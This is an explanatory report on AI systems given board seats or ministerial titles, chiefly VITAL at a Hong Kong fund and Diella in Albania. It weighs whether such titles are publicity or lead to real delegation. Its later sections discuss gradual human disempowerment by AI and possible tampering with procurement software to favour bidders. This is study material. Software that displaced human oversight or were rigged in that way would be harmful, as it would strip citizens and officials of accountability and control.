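# Symbolic appointments of AI systems to corporate boards and cabinet posts

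## What it means to give an AI system a seat or a title

Since 2014, a few companies and governments have publicly given AI systems board seats or government titles.

In the best-known corporate case, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund that invests in treatments for age-related disease, announced on 13 May 2014 that it had appointed a machine-learning program called VITAL to its board. The program searched data on life-science companies for financing trends and recommended investments, and the partners were giving it "an equal vote on investment decisions", according to the firm's press release, *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014).

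In the best-known government case, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet in September 2025. Diella had previously been a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. Rama said that it would take over public procurement (the state's buying of goods, works and services, usually through competitive tenders) and that tenders would become "100% free of corruption", as MercoPress reported in *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025).

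Giving an AI system a seat or a title may mean that people hand decisions over to it, or it may serve as publicity while the same humans go on deciding. The people behind the two appointments gave mixed signals about which they meant. Charles Groome of Deep Knowledge Ventures mentioned both purposes in Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*, where he said that the goal was "to draw attention" to developing VITAL as an independent decision maker. In Albania, Rama declared that ministers had permanently lost control of bids. About a week later, on 18 September, the parliament's screens showed a three-minute address by Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes the avatar as saying "I am not here to replace people but to help them", which describes a rather different job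 from the one Rama had announced.

### What a director, an observer and a minister do

A director is a member of the board that runs a company. Many large American companies have their legal home in Delaware. Section 141 of the state's corporation law, as printed in Justia's *2024 Delaware Code* (2024), puts a corporation's business and affairs under the management or direction of its board and requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Directors also owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care, according to the state's own summary, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*. Roughly, loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own, and care means informing oneself before deciding.

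British directors' duties include exercising independent judgment and avoiding conflicts of interest. A director who breaches them may have to return property or pay damages, and shareholders can go to court, as the accountancy site Ross Martin explains in *What duties and responsibilities does a director have?*. A director's vote therefore carries personal liability. Deep Knowledge Ventures announced an equal vote for VITAL, but VITAL could not bear that liability because a program has no money to pay damages.

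Under Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, the term "director" includes any person occupying the position, "by whatever name called". The government's explanatory notes explain that the law should reach anyone who exercises real power in the company, particularly over its decisions. Someone who takes on the role without a proper appointment is a de facto director. A "shadow director" is a person whose instructions the board is accustomed to follow, though giving professional advice does not by itself make someone a shadow director. British law thus looks at conduct before attaching the title, whereas an AI appointee receives the title first and others are left to find out what it does in the role.

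A board observer attends board meetings and sees the papers but has no vote and none of a director's duties. Investors often ask for this role so they can follow a company they have invested in. An observer's obligations to the company, above all confidentiality, come mostly from contract, and the observer is not responsible for the board's decisions. Giving an AI system an observer's seat therefore claims less for it than making it a director, though the system can still have considerable influence if the board listens to it closely.

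A cabinet minister takes part in a government's collective decisions and usually heads a ministry, with its staff, its budget and the power to issue binding acts. Ministers answer to parliament and, less directly, to voters. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) quotes the Albanian lawyer Sokol Hazizaj, who treats this accountability as the essential part of the job: "A minister is accountable to citizens — something no algorithm can be."

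Diella's official description is "virtual minister", but Diella was not among the 16 members of the cabinet that President Bajram Begaj approved on 15 September 2025. Two presidential decrees, of 12 and 15 September, made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", as JavaNews reported in *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026). When journalists asked whether this violated the constitution, Begaj stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

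Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees, and the Constitutional Court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. In its published reasons, the court described the virtual minister as an AI program without legal capacity that serves as a tool for processing procurement data. The rules on who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it. It also lacks the features that make a ministry a legal person, such as its own organisation and assets and legal responsibility for its acts (Zëri, *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026). In Albanian law, then, the title refers to software in the prime minister's charge.

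### Formal and real authority

Holding an office is different from controlling what it decides. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". These terms fit AI appointments well.

An official who must sign every public contract might approve whatever a scoring system recommends without opening the bids. The official still has formal authority, because the signature makes the contract binding. But the system's ranking determines which firm wins, so the official has lost real authority over the result.

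Aghion and Tirole built a small model to show how this comes about. A boss and a subordinate must pick one project out of several, and at the start neither knows which are any good. Each can put in effort to find out. The boss learns the truth with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss has learned it, she picks the project she likes best and ignores the subordinate's advice. If she has not, and the subordinate has, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because a blind choice could turn out far worse and the subordinate's favourite will probably suit her tolerably well. The subordinate therefore decides in practice with probability

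(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose a subordinate is well informed in 90% of cases. If the boss is informed in 80% of cases, she leaves the real choice to the subordinate in 18% of all cases (0.2 × 0.9). If her workload grows until she is informed in only 10%, that share rises to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), even though she still signs every decision and no rule has changed.

In the model, real authority moves down to subordinates when the boss is overloaded, when deadlines are urgent, when several superiors share the oversight, or when the boss has a reputation for not interfering. The boss is behaving sensibly, because given how little she knows, approving the proposal is better than guessing. So an official who always follows a system's advice need not be lazy or dazzled by it, though some may be.

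The model fits software imperfectly. In the model, the boss loses something by deferring to a subordinate because the subordinate has interests of their own, such as perks or a career. A scoring program has no such interests, but the people who build it and choose its settings may well have a stake in the outcome. If officials approve its output without reading it, some of the real authority passes to those people.

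Delegation means handing a decision to another person or system, and it can happen by rule or by habit. Aghion and Tirole use the word only for delegation by rule, where a contract, a charter or a law gives someone else the right to decide and the boss can no longer overrule them. An official who signs recommendations without reading the bids has delegated by habit, and could take the decision back by reading them. An AI appointment might lead to either kind of delegation, or to neither if the people around the system go on making the decisions themselves.

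### Four questions for every case

An AI system has a binding vote or veto only if it is granted by a rule that other members or a court would have to respect, such as a statute, a decree, a company's articles or a board resolution. A press release is not enough. Deep Knowledge Ventures' own release is a little ambiguous, because it presents the equal vote as a way for the partners to indicate a goal, namely software that could one day allocate a portfolio by itself. Even a genuine vote may have very little effect. VITAL was to be the sixth member of the board. If an investment needed four votes out of six, the program's vote would change the outcome only when exactly three of the other five members were in favour.

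It also matters who sets the system's inputs, instructions and updates. Aging Analytics, a British research company, licensed VITAL to Deep Knowledge Ventures on 5 May 2014, eight days before the announcement, and planned to keep releasing new versions. The first version covered only companies in regenerative medicine, a limit someone had chosen before the program recommended anything. A director who can consider only companies that someone else has selected is in a weak position, however much the director's vote counts.

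Staff at AKSHI, Albania's National Agency for Information Society, do this work for Diella. A month after the appointment, DW found that the government had given no details of the system's training data, its code or the humans supervising it. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril argued that this could matter for tenders because anyone able to alter the code or tamper with the training data could favour chosen bidders without leaving a trace. A corrupt human decision would then look like the machine's. He had no evidence that anyone had done this.

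Another test of a system's authority is whether there is a recorded decision that it changed. The best evidence is a case in which the humans leaned one way, the system recommended another, and the outcome followed the system's recommendation. Cases of agreement don't count, because the humans would have made the same decision without the system. Deep Knowledge Ventures reported that it had used VITAL to "inform" two investments before the appointment, which leaves open whether the partners would have made them anyway. The test can miss authority that is delegated by habit, since an official who has stopped reading the bids has no view to set against the system's and may record hardly any disagreements. A lack of recorded disagreements is therefore weaker evidence against real authority than against formal authority.

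The last question is who is responsible if the decision is wrong. In a company, it is usually the human directors. For Diella, the decrees point to Rama. The Constitutional Court added a general principle, printed by Epoka e Re in *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), that the use of a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibility or accountability. In principle, that keeps responsibility with humans, but it is harder to work out which human. Hazizaj complained in 2025 that Albania's laws on data protection and the civil service only marginally addressed the problem and did not define who is legally accountable for what an AI system does. If a tender went wrong because of a bad update, knowing that the prime minister is generally responsible for the system would not help the losing bidder much in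 finding out who made the mistake.

### The limits of the subject

AI systems make many decisions without holding a title, and these cases fall outside this report's subject even where people have handed over a lot of control. Trading algorithms are one example. The law firm Freshfields, writing about VITAL, asked where to draw the line between a company that uses AI and one that AI leads. A title does not mark that line, because a fund could let software choose all of its investments without appointing it to anything.

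Human candidates who promise to follow a chatbot are also excluded. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024, claiming to have put AI directly on the ballot, and won 327 of about 11,500 votes. In northern England, the lawyer Andrew Gray ran for parliament as an "AI-powered" candidate, promising to be guided by a program called Polis, and won 99 of about 36,000 votes. Kayser-Bril, who collected these cases, also mentions a petition to put Alisa, a virtual assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, on the ballot for the 2018 presidential election, and a New Zealand chatbot called SAM whose makers did not rule out a run for office. None of the four came close to power. If Miller or Gray had won, a human would have held the office and been accountable for it, and the promise to obey the software would not have been binding.

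Romania's Ion is a more borderline case. The Romanian government introduced it in March 2023 as "the world's first AI councilor", a system for analysing and summarising what citizens wanted. It counts as an appointment because a government gave it a title, although the job was advisory from the start. The prime minister demonstrated Ion in a live dialogue that, according to Kayser-Bril, later turned out to be staged. Ion's website had stopped responding by early 2025.

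There are two main views of such appointments. One is that the title is publicity and humans still make the decisions. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey meant roughly this when he called VITAL's vote "a gimmick" in a remark to the BBC, which the journalist Miles Klee quoted. The other view is that the title helps bring about delegation, because it gets people used to deferring to a machine and makes it easier to pass a later rule requiring them to do so.

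## The view that the title is publicity and humans still decide

People who regard these titles as publicity usually claim both that the announcer wanted attention and that humans still make the decisions. The first claim can be true without the second, since a firm might appoint a program to get a headline and find a year later that its partners had stopped arguing with the program's advice. The critics have good evidence about motive but weaker evidence about who decides, because few of them could observe the decisions.

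### The sceptics of 2014

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey called VITAL's vote a gimmick and told the BBC that the appointment was "a little bit of publicity hype". Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, told CNN that board members have to talk to one another, which VITAL could not do, so at most it could give the human members something to talk about. Simon Sharwood, a journalist at the technology site The Register, wrote that the software was "no more a Board member than Caligula's horse was a senator", referring to the Roman emperor who supposedly wanted high office for his horse.

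Broc Romanek (2014), in *Talk About Board Diversity! An Artificial Intelligence Director!*, told the readers of a corporate-law blog that the headline was "merely being cute" and that the robot was not really on the board. Romanek also asked why a board would need the software when management could use it and report the results. Companies already use most analytical tools this way, with staff running the tool and writing a paper for the directors. A seat adds nothing to the analysis, so it must serve some other purpose, most likely publicity. One possible answer to Romanek is that a seat might guarantee that directors see the analysis before they vote, even when managers would rather leave it out.

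In *Episode Eighty One* (2014) of the newsletter Things That Caught My Attention, Dan Hon traced the story's sources. The press release from VITAL's supplier cited a Business Insider article, which relied on a Betabeat article that relied on the same press release. Hon concluded that VITAL was only "voting" in an advisory capacity. But he also wrote that nobody outside Deep Knowledge Ventures knew in detail how the program would influence the firm's decisions, so his conclusion was an informed guess.

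The sceptics of 2014 were all reacting to an announcement. They hardly needed to guess at the motive, because the firm's own Charles Groome had said that the goal was to draw attention. Better evidence about who made the decisions came later, when *Robots in the Boardroom*, a study of AI and company law by the law professor Florian Möslein, reported that the human directors treated VITAL as a board member "with observer status", which would leave it without a vote.

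At least one sceptic, Alan Finkel, changed his mind. Finkel (2019), then Australia's chief scientist, told a conference of company directors that he had once used VITAL's story to get a laugh in a speech, and that most people had probably dismissed it as "a PR exercise". He then checked what had happened since and found that the firm was still in business and VITAL was still on its board, with a successor waiting. By his account, the human directors had agreed at the time of the appointment not to invest without VITAL's approval. This is compatible with Möslein's account, because directors can agree to wait for approval from a system that has no vote. If Finkel was right, VITAL had a veto in practice and humans were no longer deciding as before, even if the appointment began as publicity.

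### The critics of Diella

A month after Diella's appointment, the Albanian IT specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW that the avatar was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". It was still greeting users of the e-Albania portal with simple answers, and DW found no evidence that it had a real part in decisions.

Artan Fuga, a professor of communications and a member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, was more interested in how the avatar had helped Rama. On 18 September 2025, parliament met to hear the government's programme for a fourth term, while the opposition was disputing the election that had produced that parliament. The session broke up within minutes amid shouting and walkouts over Diella's video. Fuga told DW that the opposition "found itself debating an avatar" when it could have been debating the government's legitimacy. On this reading, the appointment had already helped Rama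 that afternoon, whether or not Diella ever handled a tender.

Opposition politicians were harsher. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's group in parliament, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy" and a "virtual facade" for theft by the government, as Pulse Nigeria (2025) reported. Sali Berisha, the party's leader and a former prime minister, called the project a publicity stunt, according to Digital Watch's *AI government minister delivers first speech in Albanian parliament*. Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* reports that Berisha is himself under suspicion over the award of public contracts. Both men had an obvious interest in dismissing the project, but Semanaj's and Fuga's points don't depend on trusting either party.

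BiEPAG's *Albania's AI Minister dilemma* (2025), an essay for a Balkan policy group by the chief editor of the Tirana publication Shota, makes a different argument. The editor writes that when Rama unveiled the cabinet, the politicians in the room had not been told who would get which post, and many looked shocked to hear their own names. The essay calls Rama's human ministers "personal automatons" and Diella his "personal doll". The portrait is hostile, but it makes a serious point. If the prime minister already controlled what his ministers decided, adding a virtual one took no authority away from any of them.

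Foreign observers mostly agreed that the main motive was image. Analysts at the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) judged Diella's purpose "largely symbolic and image-driven". A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, attributed the project to insecurity as well as ambition, describing a wish to look modern while the underlying institutions stayed fragile.

The EUISS analysts left open the possibility that the software would have an effect even if Diella's title was purely symbolic. The Albanian government had said repeatedly that elected officials would still make the formal decisions and that humans would supervise Diella. But a system that sorts and ranks information makes many "micro-decisions" before any official sees a file, and the analysts doubted that anyone could trace them.

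### Why organisations adopt structures for show

Sociologists have long had a theory for seemingly odd appointments like those of VITAL and Diella. People usually explain an organisation's formal structure, meaning its chart of offices, departments and programmes, as a way to coordinate work. Yet studies of organisations repeatedly found that people often broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and kept inspection too vague to control much. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, therefore looked for another reason why formal structures exist.

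Meyer and Rowan start with the beliefs people share about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department, a safety officer or up-to-date accounts. They call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted without checking whether the structures work. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, which means that outsiders accept it as sound, give it money and ask fewer questions. But the expected structure often gets in the way of the work. Managers can resolve the conflict by keeping the structure on the chart and letting the work go on as before, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The gap between the chart and the work survives because everybody avoids looking at it closely and relies instead on "confidence and good faith".

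Technology is one of their main examples. They write that accepted techniques make an organisation look "appropriate, rational, and modern" and help it avoid charges of negligence, whether or not they improve efficiency. Perhaps nobody reads, understands or believes econometric studies (statistical analyses of economic data), they say, but the studies still reassure investors beforehand, and managers can cite them as proof of prudence if the plan fails. VITAL could serve the same purpose, since a fund whose biotechnology investments fail can tell its backers that it considered fifty parameters before investing.

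Decoupling should also be easiest where outsiders cannot readily judge results. Meyer and Rowan contrast schools and similar bodies, whose output is hard to appraise, with producers whose output customers can inspect. A fund that invests in treatments for ageing may wait many years to learn whether it chose well. In public procurement, outsiders can see who won a tender but cannot easily tell whether the best bid won. In both cases, a gap between title and practice could stay hidden for some time.

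Part of the theory fits these appointments badly. Meyer and Rowan explain why organisations copy structures that everybody already accepts, and they warn that an organisation with a unique structure loses legitimacy because it has no accepted account of what it is doing. Nobody expected a fund to have a software director in 2014, or a government to have a virtual minister. The jokes about Caligula's horse look like the loss of legitimacy that the theory predicts. The theory works better if one separates the title from what it advertised. Data-driven investing, digital government and clean tenders were all respectable goals that the announcers could claim credit for pursuing, and the unusual title got those goals into the news.

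### Plans that companies announced and did not carry out

Meyer and Rowan developed the idea of decoupling from close study of schools. Decoupling is harder to measure across many organisations, because researchers have to compare what each one adopted with what it did. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, found a case where they could make that comparison.

They studied share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from investors. In the 1980s large investors worried that managers were wasting spare cash on empire-building and perks. Companies could reassure them by announcing plans to return the cash through buybacks, and share prices typically rose when they did. But these plans did not oblige a company to buy any shares, so managers could benefit from the higher share price and still keep the cash.

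Westphal and Zajac studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies. Between September 1986 and December 1990 these companies adopted 544 buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. For each year, Westphal and Zajac divided the number of shares a company had bought by the number it could still buy under its plan. A company that could buy 10 million shares and bought 2 million would score 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 would measure the decoupling.

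They found more decoupling where the chief executive had more power over the board. They measured that power by combining the chief executive's tenure relative to the directors', how many directors had joined since the chief executive took office, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how many shares the directors owned. Decoupling was also more likely in companies that had done it before or shared directors with companies that had. Managers seem to have learned from their own or others' experience that an announcement could be enough.

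Westphal and Zajac had earlier studied long-term incentive plans, which many companies adopted from the early 1970s and which were meant to tie the chief executive's pay to the share price. In 54% of cases, the company never granted any shares under the plan. Share prices rose after adoption whether or not companies carried out the plans.

A company may announce a buyback sincerely and still not finish it, because its share price rises until buying looks like poor value or because it needs the cash. But David Ikenberry, a finance professor who had studied buybacks for 15 years, worried about "cheap talk and empty promises" from struggling firms. In a study of more than 7,600 programmes from 1980 to 2000, firms in financial distress were less likely to follow through, which supported his concern, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau.

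Disclosure seems to narrow the gap between what companies announce and what they do. From January 2004, the American securities regulator required companies to report their share repurchases each quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) followed the 365 repurchase programmes announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete them. Other changes between the two periods may have contributed, but disclosure is a plausible explanation because an empty announcement is less attractive when the figures will come out three months later.

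None of this research concerned AI, and it can't show that VITAL or Diella was an empty title. It does show that large organisations often announce a policy, collect the benefit and do little, which makes the publicity view a reasonable starting assumption. It also suggests being most suspicious of promises that are hard to enforce or check. Rama had governed since 2013 and his party held 83 of the 140 seats in parliament, so few people in government could have made him carry out the promise. No rule required him or Deep Knowledge Ventures to publish regular figures on what the system had decided. Rama promised Diella all public tenders, so the equivalent of Westphal and Zajac's score would be the share of tenders that Diella decided.

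### What the announcer gains, and what it costs

The most obvious gain is press coverage. Gizmodo reported the appointment in *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member*, even while calling it "probably an attempt to attract media attention". Nearly five years later, Finkel opened his speech to the company directors with VITAL, which was a lot of exposure for a small fund on another continent.

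Investors are a second audience for this publicity. Möslein cites a December 2015 press release about a new Deep Knowledge Ventures fund as the source for the investments that VITAL had helped to approve. The firm may therefore have found VITAL's story useful in raising money, though no evidence has emerged that anyone invested because of it. Rama was courting business too. In the session where Diella's video played, he also promoted "AI 4", an accelerator meant to recruit talent from Albania and its diaspora and build new companies, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albanian PM’s presentation of AI ‘minister’ to MPs ends in chaos*.

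Albania also wanted good publicity because it hopes to join the European Union. By October 2025 it had opened 28 of the 33 chapters of the membership talks, and it wanted to close them all by 2027. Corruption was an obstacle. The EUISS analysts note that the EU's 2024 progress report still called it "a serious concern", and that one in four users of Albanian public services admitted paying a bribe in the previous year. Appointing a minister who, in Rama's phrase, "has no cousins" responded to that concern in a way that foreign newspapers would cover. Fortune (2025) reported that Rama was presenting Diella as a symbol of transparency and innovation.

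It is less clear whether it worked in Brussels. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, visited Tirana that October, praised Albania as a dependable partner and spoke of AI as a way to bring the region into the single market. But according to BiEPAG's essay, a Commission spokesperson encouraged Albania to comply with the EU's AI Act. The EUISS analysts called the appointment a governance dilemma and a security concern for the EU.

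These gains required little from the announcers. Deep Knowledge Ventures had already licensed VITAL, Diella was already answering questions on e-Albania, and no human director or minister had to give up a seat. The drawbacks were mainly ridicule and, in Albania, a court case. The EUISS analysts add that the title made Diella a more tempting target for hackers. But an announcer can drop the idea later without repaying anyone.

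The announcement is easy to make, which also limits what an outsider can learn from it. Suppose one prime minister really means to let software choose the winners of tenders, and another only wants the headline. Both can hold the same press conference just as easily, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. An outsider could learn more from a step that only the first would take, such as giving up the legal power to overrule the system's choice.

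### The title as a shield

Some critics think the title does harm even if nobody hands over any decision. The people who run the system choose its data and supplier and set the criteria for the winning bid, but the title makes it look to the public as if a machine made the choice. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) quoted a Facebook user as saying, "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella." The Lowy Institute's commentary reported a similar joke from the region, "blame the bot".

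BiEPAG's essay describes how this could work. Besides the tampering Kayser-Bril warned of, the system could learn old favouritism from past contracts. If a losing bidder complained, the government could deflect the complaint onto the machine, either by presenting the result as a matter of mathematics or, if it was too embarrassing to defend, by blaming an "algorithmic glitch". The French AI researcher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia was worried about the first excuse. He warned that people who assume a machine is neutral may end up submitting to it without question, Madhyamam reported.

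The people behind Diella were hard to identify, so a bidder who suspected a rigged tender would not have known whose engineers to ask about. AKSHI ran the system, but Tirana Times, relying on local media, linked the project closely to the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's consultancy, which had presented "Diella 2.0" as part of its own work. The EUISS analysts found signs that Diella used OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers, though no official document confirmed it.

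In January 2026, after prosecutors had begun investigating AKSHI, the journalist Katerina Sula called Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money (*Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, 2026). Proof of wrongdoing at the agency would not by itself establish that the title had helped to hide it, since officials were corrupt long before there was a virtual minister.

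Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) helps explain why a shield of this kind would appeal to a politician. Hood, a political scientist, argues that people blame an official when they see avoidable harm and believe the official was responsible for it. Officials can therefore argue that no harm occurred (which Hood calls a presentational strategy), arrange for someone else to hold the responsibility (an agency strategy), or choose procedures that leave little room for personal judgment, so that nobody seems to have made a choice (a policy strategy). A virtual minister could serve all three purposes. Rama's talk of incorruptible tenders makes people less likely to suspect harm, the title gives them someone else to hold responsible, and the software looks like a procedure that leaves no room for judgment.

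Research on automation usually finds blame shifting the other way, from the machine to the human. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), describes accidents in which a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude lost control. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the design that had left them so poorly prepared. Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

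Elish described people taking the blame for the failures of machines. Critics of Diella fear the reverse, that blaming the machine will protect the humans who control it. The reversal is incomplete because a pilot who is blamed can lose a career, but no one suffers if Diella is blamed. If the public demanded punishment, a junior official who had signed the papers might well receive it, which would repeat Elish's pattern.

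The shield argument is in tension with the mockery of Diella. People will blame Diella for a bad tender only if they believe that Diella decided it, and a public that treats the minister as a joke will go on blaming Rama. The Facebook user rejected the excuse before anyone had used it. But the appointment can also shield people by making it hard to prove who was responsible. A bidder may be sure that someone fixed the result and still be unable to say who changed which setting. Published records would help with that problem in a way that general scepticism would not.

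The best reply to the shield argument is that an appointment can also name a responsible human. The Albanian decrees put Prime Minister Rama in charge of setting up and running the virtual minister. Without them, AKSHI or the ministry making the purchase might have had to answer for a bad result from procurement software. The decrees made it hard for Rama to tell parliament that the system was somebody else's responsibility. Deep Knowledge Ventures' announcement named no such person, although the human directors kept their ordinary duties.

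The reply works well against the excuse that the machine did it. It works less well against concealment, because naming Rama does not reveal who interfered with a particular tender. It also depends on whether someone can hold the named person to account, and a prime minister with a comfortable majority has little to fear from a vote in parliament. Experiments on whether people behave less honestly when a machine acts for them are also relevant to the shield argument, but they study delegation to machines in general, not the effects of giving a machine a title.

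### What this view predicts

If the title is publicity, whoever announces the appointment is likely to avoid giving the system any power that could later be inconvenient. There would probably be no binding rule obliging humans to follow its choices. Where the announcement mentions a vote or control over tenders, the legal documents would probably grant less. A rule that prevented a minister or a board from overruling the system would be strong evidence against this view.

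There should also be no recorded decision that the system changed, however often officials say it helps or informs them. The same follows from the shield argument, but if that argument is right, officials should also point to the system and its neutrality when somebody challenges a contract. If the title was only for show, they will have little reason to mention it by then.

Finally, if this view is right, the titles should lapse. The announcer gets most of the attention in the first few weeks, but the software needs maintenance and updates for years. Nobody would need to dismiss the appointee. People would mention it less often, a promised new version might never appear, and the humans would carry on without having to replace it. An organisation that depended on the system would notice when it stopped, because somebody would have to take over its decisions.

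## The view that titles lead to real delegation

Some people expect that AI appointments made for publicity will eventually give software real power over decisions. Advocates hope it will take over decisions that humans make badly or corruptly. Critics fear that humans will gradually give up control of their institutions and be unable to get it back.

### The people who want software to decide

Rama described the transfer of tender decisions to Diella as a step-by-step process, and Deep Knowledge Ventures' partners spoke of companies run by software. Both expected delegation to take time, so their systems' lack of power at first hardly counts against them. Even if Diella decided nothing in its first month, Rama could say it was on schedule. People can check his claim about procurement because he gave a timetable, but the prediction that software will one day run companies has no deadline.

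Advocates point to the faults of human decision makers. An official scoring bids may have a cousin among the bidders, and an investor may be swayed by a founder's charm. A program that scores every bid by the same published criteria would at least treat the cousin's bid like any other, provided nobody had tampered with it.

A public title might make it harder to abandon a plan to let an AI system award contracts. Officials who profit from the old way of awarding contracts have reason to delay the plan, and a prime minister who has publicly promised incorruptible tenders would be embarrassed to let them. But the embarrassment of giving up would be small and would fade.

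### The fear of losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, governments and markets serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they depend on people. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has to look after them to some extent. Governments that are funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

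If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other governments would need their citizens less too. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. Officials who wanted to check the answers might need more AI to do it. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and states adopt the technology for fear of falling behind their rivals.

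Some of the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues list for governments resemble Rama's case for Diella. AI systems, if people manage to control them, don't take bribes, build their own power bases or defy their superiors out of conviction. All of this appeals to governments, but the obedience is also part of the danger, because officials who can refuse an order are a check on whoever gives it. A clerk told to favour a minister's friend may refuse or call a journalist, while software set up to favour the friend will do it every time.

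The paper accepts that a state run this way might have less petty corruption and better public services. Diella's success would therefore not reassure these critics, because it would give the government a good reason to extend the system to other offices. Each extension would leave fewer officials able to object.

The paper does not discuss board seats, ministerial posts or any other title for an AI system. Its argument is about who does the work, and would apply equally to an unnamed ranking program. It supports the fear that delegation is coming, but not the claim that titles help cause it. The most relevant part is its list of remedies, which includes cultural norms that favour human agency and oppose AI with too much autonomy. Calling a program a minister might weaken such norms, although the jokes that followed may have strengthened them.

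*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Rapid recent progress makes this plausible for AI as a whole, but it is less plausible for a particular appointee, because someone has to keep paying for the updates. Competitive pressure to delegate also varies. A fund gains nothing by deferring to a program that picks worse investments than its partners do, and an Albanian procurement office has no competitors.

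### How a title might turn into a rule

A title could lead to delegation by first making the idea of a machine in office familiar. Staff might then begin to send papers through the system. After a while their skills and records would depend on it, and anyone who wanted to overrule it would have to explain why. Finally, lawmakers or directors would rewrite the rules to match what people were already doing.

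Diella's appointment made the idea familiar, but people can still find a familiar idea absurd. EUISS reports that 75% of Albanians distrust political parties and 60% distrust parliament, so some might prefer software to politicians. The EUISS analysts expected the reverse, that a virtual minister could reduce public trust further. Either is possible, but neither is much evidence of what procurement staff will do in their daily work.

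For files to pass through the system, someone has to change the procedure so that none can be decided without the system's score. A title can help if it comes with a powerful sponsor. The prime minister backed Diella, and officials may be more willing to cooperate with his project than with a new tool from the IT department. At Deep Knowledge Ventures, the directors reportedly agreed not to invest without VITAL's approval, which would have made the system a required step in the same way. But in these examples human instructions change the procedure, and a manager can give the same instructions about an ordinary spreadsheet.

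A title could matter more for people's skills, because an announcement can affect them before the software works. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people expect machines to take over a task, so employers spend less on training for it and workers stop learning it, which makes the takeover more likely. When a government appoints a virtual minister for procurement, procurement officials can see which work it expects to automate. Young officials might then specialise in something else, and in a few years the office would have fewer people who could judge a bid unaided. According to EUISS, only 32% of Albania's population has basic digital skills and 9% has better than basic ones, so the country also has few people to spare for checking software.

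Aghion and Tirole's formula illustrates how large this effect could be. Suppose an official understands 60% of tenders well enough to choose for herself, and the system produces a useful ranking for 90%. The system then decides 36% of tenders in practice (0.4 × 0.9). If the official falls out of practice and understands only 30%, the figure rises to 63% (0.7 × 0.9). This happens only if officials believe the announcement. Those who agree with Semanaj that Diella is just a chatbot have no reason to let their skills decline.

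Overruling the system may also become harder, even if officials are free to do it. An official who accepts the system's ranking of bidders signs a form, but one who rejects it may have to write a memo and defend it to a superior. Suppose she would choose a different bidder in 20 tenders out of 100 but feels strongly about only 5. If each disagreement takes an afternoon, she will probably accept the system's choice in the other 15. The system would then decide those 15 tenders, although no rule gives it that power.

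The title itself could discourage officials from overruling the system. An official who overrules a supposedly incorruptible minister may be suspected of taking a bribe, while correcting an unnamed scoring tool would not hurt her reputation. The EUISS analysts recommend that a human always sign off on high-risk uses of AI such as procurement. That would preserve the official's formal authority, but she could still come under suspicion for using it.

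The last step is to change the rules. If officials have accepted the ranking in nearly every case for years, their signature looks like a formality that delays contracts, and someone will propose abolishing it. Kulveit and colleagues imagine governments starting to treat human input as a source of error or delay and deliberately removing it from some decisions. Unlike the earlier steps, this one can't happen unnoticed, because somebody has to draft the rule and others have to vote for it. In Albania it would also conflict with the Constitutional Court's principle that a technological tool cannot transfer or replace public powers.

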